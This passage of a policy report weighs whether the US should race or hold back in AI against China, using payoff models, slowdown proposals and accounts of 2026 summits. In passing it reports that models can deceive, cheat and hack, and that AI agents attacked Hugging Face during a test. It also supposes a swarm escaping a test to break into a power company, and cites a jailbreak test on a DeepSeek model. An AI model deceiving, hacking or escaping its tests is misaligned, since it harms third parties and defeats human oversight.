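2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

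Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

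The second step can't safely provide that much time by itself. Without China's cooperation, democracies can delay their AI only by the length of their lead before China passes them. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps advancing at the pace American companies kept before slowing down. If American companies stop, China catches up in seven months. If they halve their speed, China catches up in 14 months, but American AI has still been delayed by only seven months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028 would cover Amodei's extra year or two, but the United States doesn't have that lead yet.

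American companies can slow down more if Chinese companies depend on copying their models, because the Chinese companies would then have less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls, which slow China directly. Lifland thinks even this would leave far too little time, because learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

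In November 2026 Amodei proposed US legislation to implement pacing and announced voluntary measures. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

Lifland reports AI Futures Project estimates which suggest that the six-week training delay, the most eye-catching of these measures, postpones dangerous capabilities the least, by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can start later with better methods.

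A waiting period does more because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain.

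The strength of the objection that slowing down helps China depends on the length of the delay. By these estimates, two or three days would use up about 1 per cent of a seven-month US lead. Two months would use up a little under a third, which is a real loss if China doesn't wait too, but the United States would still be ahead. The objection would be much stronger against a pause of a year or more that China didn't join.

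The same numbers give reason to doubt that the voluntary measures make the world much safer, since a delay too short to help China also leaves little time for new safety research. The training delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks of security work is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Lifland supports a longer waiting period and would also limit how much computing power companies use for AI research.

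### If capability levels off

Developers would probably be less likely to lose control of AI if its capability levelled off below superintelligence. Researchers could study similar models for years, and people would have a better chance of stopping a system that misbehaved. But even if capability levelled off at that of the models that attacked Hugging Face, companies would still be running thousands of agents that can break into other people's computers.

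A developer would also gain less by cutting corners if a rival's success were only a commercial setback. Enmity in the two-team example might then fall from 1 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster with full information would fall from 42 per cent to 5 per cent.

A plateau could also make the teams more alike, which would raise the risk again. With full information, the risk in the model depends only on the ratio of µ to e. If µ also fell tenfold, because every company had nearly the same skill, the risk would return to 42 per cent, though a disaster with weaker AI should do less harm. Companies with nearly identical models would still compete on price and release dates, and safety tests raise costs and delay releases.

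If AI capabilities approached a ceiling, a company would lose much less by waiting than it does today, because a competitor's next model would be only slightly better. But a company that thought it had found a way past the ceiling would have a strong reason to hurry and to keep the discovery secret. External evaluators working inside the company might be the only outsiders who noticed.

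## When is racing in a country's own interest?

Racing can be dangerous for everyone and still be each country's best choice. A government that fears war and uncontrollable AI may fear losing the race even more. Its best choice also depends on what the other government does, so game theorists analyse such situations with a payoff table, which shows how good each combination of choices is for each player.

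If the United States and China can each race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the value of each outcome to the United States in two games. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

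The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to represent the view of people who favour racing. In this game the United States should race whatever China does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. A treaty would not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

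Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their version, the United States prefers to hold back if China does (a payoff of 10 instead of 2) and to race if China races (1 instead of 0). Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. A race is also stable, although both sides would rather avoid it and each races only because it expects the other to.

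Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman fear that winning the race could end American democracy, even if the superintelligence worked perfectly. The few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Given these dangers, they argue, a country that put its own survival first would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, even if it could be the only one to do so.

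### How much trust does restraint need?

In a trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs above, an 11 per cent chance that China will hold back is enough for the United States to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

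That conclusion also depends on how bad it is to be the only country that holds back. People who expect the loser to be permanently dominated would value this outcome at about −20 instead of 0. At −20, the United States would need to be 72 per cent confident that China would hold back too. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but two nervous governments could easily end up racing.

Inspections can also weaken a country's security. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case than most, since a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI development and would be separate from the rest of the economy. This is doubtful, because companies have so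 far made AI more capable by improving the models they already sell, often in the same data centres. Inspectors might therefore have to look at a lot of ordinary business.

### Would a country rather win alone?

A government might still prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States cares only about survival but still decides to build superintelligence. It thinks that its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as disastrous, whether or not China keeps control. Building therefore halves the risk. But the United States would stop if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, so the example does not show that it wants to win for its own sake.

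Katzke and Futerman assume that countries seek security rather than expansion, but the Trump administration has announced a race for "global dominance". A government that wanted more than survival might accept some risk of disaster in order to win, even if China had promised to hold back.

How much risk would be too much? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works this out with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is above

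W / (W + D)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad, it is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. The race is a trust dilemma above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued in a tweet that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash contrasted superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using, so both sides can keep them as a deterrent. In Ash's view, building a superintelligence is the same as using it, and a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival has switched one on. The harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a country that builds alone can't lose the race. Ash's worry still matters, because it raises the level of trust each side needs before it will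 hold back.

One reader of the post objected that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from a disaster, because the winner would shape the whole future. The reader added that leaders could personally benefit if superintelligence cured ageing. A leader might therefore want to race even if the country would be better off holding back.

### When a rival is already racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, also find that the type of game depends on the payoffs. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less effort on safety. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. Being first is worth A and being second B, and accelerating costs both countries c in added catastrophic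 risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the gain in the chance of winning, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If this product is less than c, both countries can safely hold back as long as each expects the other to.

In every version of Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This is a strong argument for racing, but it assumes that both countries bear the full cost c as soon as one of them accelerates, so the second adds no further risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival races.

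They also consider countries that choose again every year until somebody builds AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular year, provided that careful development earns more in the meantime, because a country that cheats gives up years of those earnings for a small chance of winning soon. Cheating becomes more tempting as AGI seems closer. In Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, however, repeating the game makes competition worse. The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, can make cooperation possible.

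### A model with four worlds

The most detailed case that a pause can be selfishly rational comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, it treats safety as a drag on speed, but it lets a catastrophe be worse than losing. Each of two countries either pauses to make its AI safe or races. The result depends on five quantities:

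| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | the capability gap between leader and follower | 0 if they are level |
| W | the winner's advantage | 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | any size; a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ | technological uncertainty | above 0 |
| s | the chance that the winner's AI is safe | 1 after pausing, 0.85 after racing |

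A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −C. When both race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead, so the chance is 50 per cent if they are level. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and raises an even chance to 82 per cent.

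Suppose that the two countries are level, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes all (W = 1). If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.6. If the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence is greater than that, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". Their formulas give these ranges when W is 1 and σ is 0.1:

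| World | What the countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | level, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | level, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | level, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | the leader pauses and the follower races | a gap of 0.2, C from 1.4 to 3.6 |

Opponents of an American pause fear subversion, in which only the follower races. With a gap (Δ) of 0.2, the follower has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both countries pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races alone. The leader still does better by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add a 15 per cent risk of disaster to each of its own wins. A pause is therefore not always a mistake, even if the rival takes advantage of it, but nobody knows how to convert the American lead in months into a value of Δ.

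The model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, one country always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, and superintelligence built after a pause is always perfectly safe. A real pause could leave some of the danger in place, or last for decades without producing a safe design. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas contain no outcome in which nobody succeeds. A higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict, which favours pausing because extra speed then adds less to a country's chance of winning. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the threshold for two evenly matched countries from 1.6 to 0.8.

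### A smaller prize leaves more room for a pause

The winner's advantage has a large effect. For two level countries with σ at 0.1, the formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

When W is 0.05, the loser gets 95 per cent of what the winner gets, provided there is no catastrophe. Racing for the other 5 per cent puts that 95 per cent at risk too, so pausing is best whatever the rival does. When W is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even at C = 0, because a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits that the loser would have shared.

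W depends heavily on whether AI capability levels off. If AI progress compounds, W could be large. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that a country far enough ahead could also use its lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects. If capability levels off early, W is small, but it could still be large if capability levels off at a high level.

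A ceiling would probably also reduce the danger of losing control, so lowering W while leaving both C and the 15 per cent risk unchanged would be misleading.

### Is the risk really 15 per cent?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction are about 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The 15 per cent figure lies within this range, but the surveys give no particular reason to choose it.

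A bigger problem is that these estimates cover the total danger from advanced AI, whereas the model's input is the danger that racing adds. If someone thought that AI had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that pausing would only reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the added risk would be five percentage points.

The threshold depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. If racing gave the same boost to a country's odds but added only 5 per cent risk, C would have to exceed 6.8, instead of 1.6, for two evenly matched countries to keep a mutual pause. At 30 per cent, the threshold would be 0.3. In the original formulas, taking less risk also means gaining less speed, which gives a threshold of 2.9 at 5 per cent, but Roussel and colleagues offer no evidence for the exact relationship between risk and speed.

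Governments act on their estimates of C, which Roussel and colleagues argue are rising. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. A later poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This shows growing concern about AI, but it doesn't show that governments fear AI more than they fear each other. Trump's decision to call off the cybersecurity order suggests the opposite. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and wants a ban on superintelligence.

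### The case against racing

Leonard Dung, another of the seven, had already argued with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that racing is in nobody's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who favour racing underrate its risks, overrate its benefits and neglect the alternatives. They start from the prisoner's dilemma and correct it three times:

| Outcome for one country | Starting point | Risks counted | Benefits discounted | Alternatives added |
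|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better alignment can't remove every risk. A small group could still use obedient AI to seize power, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Laws and international agreements could help, but they take time, and racing leaves less of it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

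Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discount the benefits of racing because dominance may require a very large lead. A country with AI at "level 30" might dominate a rival stuck at level 15, but not one at level 29 that can steal the newest model. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap quickly, but that speed would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

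Their main alternative is cooperation, which could mean shared safety research, common testing rules or an agreement not to build AGI yet, backed by inspections and sanctions. They also consider deterrence through threats of sabotage but are undecided about it. Mazarr doubts such threats are credible.

The table understates part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case. A country that races alone also risks losing control, but its payoff stays at 4 when the risks are counted. The last correction, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, is more generous to their case. Before that correction, racing is never worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The trust dilemma appears only with the increase to 5, much of which depends on agreements that nobody yet knows how to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum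 acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

### Would China hold back too?

The argument is weakest on how the rival will respond. Even in the final column, a country does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a rival is much less likely to race if it sees the other country holding back.

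Holding back could be in the American interest even if China would probably race anyway. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. With the final payoffs, racing is then worth 1 to the United States, and holding back is worth 5 times the chance that China also holds back. Holding back is the better choice if that chance is above 20 per cent. If the American choice had no influence on China's, the chance would have to be above 33 per cent.

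American talk of dominance gives Chinese leaders a motive to race, so it may influence whether they do. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in 2026 fits the last point. But even if the United States showed restraint, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still have commercial reasons to pursue AGI.

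The Biological Weapons Convention, which Abraham and colleagues cite as an example of rivals agreeing to restrain themselves, failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Giving up biological weapons did little harm to US security, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so W in the Roussel model was small. If superintelligence brought lasting dominance, holding back while a rival secretly continued could be fatal.

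### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the prize and the added danger combine. Suppose racing raises the United States' chance of being first by 20 percentage points.

- If AI compounds, winning instead of losing is worth 1, and racing adds a 0.05 chance of a catastrophe that costs C.
- If AI levels off, winning instead of losing is worth 0.05, and racing adds a 0.01 chance of the same catastrophe.

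The catastrophe could be a war or a loss of control. C is how bad it would be relative to losing the race when AI compounds, so C = 2 means twice as bad.

If AI compounds, the benefit of racing is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the harm is 0.05 × C, so racing is in a country's interest if C is below 4. If AI levels off, the benefit is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the harm is 0.01 × C, so racing is in its interest if C is below 1.

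Many people should reach the same answer about racing in both kinds of world. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be less bad than losing (C below 1) should favour racing in both, and someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad should oppose it in both. The answer depends on the kind of world only if C is between 1 and 4. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship lowers C, because it makes losing almost as bad as any catastrophe, while the prospect of human extinction raises it.

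At C = 2, racing is worth +0.1 if AI compounds and −0.01 if it levels off. It therefore pays on average if the chance of compounding is above about 9 per cent. This seems to favour racing strongly, since few people who follow AI closely would now give compounding less than a 9 per cent chance. But the result is fragile. The next table keeps C at 2 and changes only the risk that racing adds if AI compounds:

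| Added risk if AI compounds | Racing pays if the chance of compounding is above |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.08 | 20% |
| 0.09 | 33% |
| 0.15 | never |

If the risk is 0.15, racing is a loss in both worlds. Risks of 0.05 and 0.15 lead to opposite policies, but nobody can estimate this risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

China's response could also reverse the result. If China sped up in reply, racing might raise the American chance of being first by only 0.05 instead of 0.2. Racing would then be worthwhile only if C were below 1 when AI compounds, or below 0.25 when it levels off. At C = 2, racing would be a net loss in both cases, even if the Chinese effort added no danger.

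The 9 per cent threshold also assumes that compounding always lets the winner dominate. A leader with far better AI might still be unable to find the other side's submarines. Suppose winning is then worth only 0.05, as it is when AI levels off, but racing still adds a 0.05 chance of catastrophe. At C = 2, racing is then worth 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, a loss nearly as large as the 0.1 gain when the winner can dominate. If compounding has a 50 per cent chance, racing pays only if the winner could dominate in more than about 53 per cent of the cases where AI compounds. If compounding were certain, the figure would still be 47 per cent. With these numbers, someone who is sure that AI will compound but doubts that it can overcome nuclear deterrence should oppose racing.

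## Which American policies hold up whether or not AI levels off?

American officials have to choose policies before anyone knows whether AI progress will compound or level off, and the experts they consult disagree. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and found enough doubt about the technology to allow incompatible pictures of the future. Many people expect an arms race that could be over by 2030, while CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* asks whether AI might instead reward restraint. A government this unsure should prefer policies that help in either case and be slow to do anything it can't reverse.

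### Eight possible worlds

The most complete attempt to plan this way is by Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They ask three questions:

- Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for a long time and remains much better at some tasks than others?
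- Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or mainly using AI and imitating American advances?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| AI | Copying | China | Advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit, explore mutual restraint |
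| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety, earn other countries' trust |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, strengthen cyber and biological defences, work with China to keep AI from rogue states |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a short lead to build defences |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, adopt AI quickly, keep export controls |
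| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety, medicine and education |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad with public finance, publish or license safe models |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the default abroad, let investment follow revenue |

If superintelligence is coming and is hard to copy, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to protect its models against theft and sabotage. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, they see little point in secrecy and would rather have the world running on American models. Wrongly publishing a model is riskier than wrongly keeping it secret. Secrecy would lose some customers, but publication can't be reversed and may give away a decisive lead.

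They think some priorities remain important in most of the worlds: computing power and energy, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research and talent, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and alliances. The list is too broad to help much with a budget. Their procedure is more useful. Officials would pick the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, even if those seem unlikely. The government would keep a plan ready for all eight worlds.

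The framework doesn't address whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman say that a later version might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence, once superintelligence seems within reach. That is late, because the risk of catastrophe can determine whether racing makes sense at all. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan had earlier called such existential questions "imponderable", though he said he took them seriously. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, thought this left a gap where good leadership might matter most.

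The three answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back.

### Seven policies in two worlds

The next table reduces the eight worlds to the two this report has used throughout, and adds whether the United States could reverse each policy.

| Policy | If AI compounds | If AI levels off | Can the United States reverse it? |
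|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash programme | Might widen the lead, but adds danger | Mostly wasted | Only partly, once China has responded |
| Chip export controls | Slow China when months matter most | Useful for some years | Yes, but China keeps any factories it has built |
| Protection of model weights | Essential | Useful for the most dangerous models | Yes, by publishing them later |
| Faster adoption at home | Helps mainly with defence | The main source of advantage | Mostly |
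| Safety research | Essential | Useful against misuse and errors | No need |
| Crisis communication | Useful | Useful | Yes |
| Verified mutual slowdown | Very valuable if inspections work | Little benefit, little cost | Yes, but the lead may be gone |

A crash programme holds up worst. It would mean public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest considering it in only one of their eight worlds. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 80 per cent, and the chances that copying will be hard and that China will race at 50 per cent each, would give that world a 20 per cent chance if the three questions are independent.

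The strongest objection is that the programme could help to create the situation it was meant for, because China would probably notice it and then have a reason to race or to attack. Supporters can reply that a government that waits for certainty will start building too late. That is a good reason to draw up plans, choose sites and build power stations, which the country can use anyway, but not a good enough reason to start the programme itself.

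Export controls hold up better. Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find methods that get more out of every chip. A shortage of chips also limits distillation, which takes computing power. If AI levels off, controls still limit how many copies of a model China can run, but they could also make it harder for American companies to build data centres abroad.

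The main objection to chip controls is that they push China to do without American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few while it tries to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks China is probably many years behind. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. China would certainly have tried to build its own supply anyway, but controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If those chipmakers succeed, a slowdown will also be harder to verify, because chips are easier for inspectors to track when a few companies outside China make most of them.

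Protecting model weights is a safer policy because a company can always publish them later. The most serious objection, implied by Katzke and Futerman's argument, is that China has more reason to attack a project it can't steal from. But leaving weights exposed to Chinese spies also exposes them to criminals. Even good security can't prevent distillation, so Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fake accounts is illegal, and wants the government to help companies share information about it.

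Adopting AI faster at home would be most valuable if AI levels off, but it would also help with defence if AI compounds. Sullivan said on the podcast that the United States led at the frontier but was behind in applying AI to national security, which he blamed on the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy. The danger is that people will give AI important jobs before they understand how it fails. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test. Agencies can reduce this danger by starting with work that people can check and undo, such as repairing software, and leaving decisions about force until much later.

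Safety research is useful whether or not AI levels off, but for different reasons. If AI progress compounds, the main task is to keep control of systems smarter than their makers. If it levels off, Sullivan and Feldman expect the concern to shift to misuse in biology, cyberattacks and war. Critics object that some safety research speeds up the race. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a company may then feel safe enough to build something more powerful. Public money is therefore better spent on monitoring, outside testing and security than on getting models to follow instructions.

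The United States also has a selfish reason to help China with safety. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, an American government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A terrorist could use a Chinese model against Americans, so teaching Chinese developers to test for such misuse would make both countries safer.

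### Lead first or slow down first?

People who want to avoid an uncontrolled race disagree most about when to negotiate with China. Anthropic wants the United States to build a long lead and then negotiate from a position of strength, while the AI Futures Project wants it to pause and negotiate before its lead runs out.

Anthropic asks policymakers to do three things by 2028: close the gaps in chip controls, stop distillation, and promote exports of American AI. In its hopeful scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China doesn't match them until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, and a close race to push companies and governments to skip safety measures.

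A long American lead would make cheating less tempting. Suppose both countries agree to stop, China continues in secret, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding out. They would have about a 52 per cent chance of catching China before it draws level if it starts seven months behind, and about an 85 per cent chance if it starts 18 months behind.

The problem with Anthropic's plan is that the United States would get its comfortable lead at about the same time as the danger, since Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Chinese leaders might also see the measures that lengthen the lead as preparation to dominate them, and so come to the talks with less trust. The plan is much easier to defend if AI levels off, because there would then be plenty of time to negotiate after 2028.

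Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks no American lead is long enough to make the risk very small, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. He wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed, he would have the United States resume development only as fast as it must to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.

This plan uses up lead time during the talks, so four months of talks could cut a seven-month lead to three. American negotiators would also have to judge whether China was stalling. China would have an obvious reason to stall, and analysts think it already does so on trade. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would reply that a short lead is worth giving up if the alternative is a superintelligence that nobody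 can control.

Lifland says the agreement could take the form of a draft treaty published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including David Abecassis, who also criticised MAIM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Because neither side trusts the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

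Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that better methods could make their limits useless. The second problem is harder. If developers halve the computing power they need every year, a training run that would take 16 times the limit today will fit under it in four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or enforce the ban on research, which would be difficult because a few researchers are much easier to hide than a data centre.

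If AI levels off by itself, such a strict treaty would do more harm than good. Companies would give up better medical and scientific models, and governments would have to inspect many ordinary data centres, to prevent something that was not going to happen soon. A looser agreement that limited only the largest new training runs would do much less harm, because those runs would have brought little further progress.

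Sullivan would try something less ambitious than a treaty of this kind. He told the podcast that the two countries should "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent a conflict, and he doubts that any grand bargain could end the competition. His approach is the closest to what the two governments have done so far.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

In September 2026 Trump hosted Xi in Washington for a three-day summit. The two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House, which now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had adopted the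 term. The Chinese statement, released a day later, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The agreement left out most of what the channel needs to work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They also did not announce any limit on training or any inspections.

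The White House did not want to go much further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

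Even a modest channel could be valuable. Suppose a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face escapes from an American test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see a sophisticated attack from American computers and might blame the American government. A warning sent through the channel within the hour could prevent retaliation.

The strongest objection is that a real attacker would send the same message. The two countries could address this by agreeing in advance what evidence should come with an alert, such as the AI's activity logs and the addresses of the computers it used. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, also wants shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. A channel also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American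 counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times had reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. The main result Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself.

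China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), was vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and said AI should always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is hard to enforce. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets in ten seconds counts as "involved", and satellites could not show whether the officer read the list.

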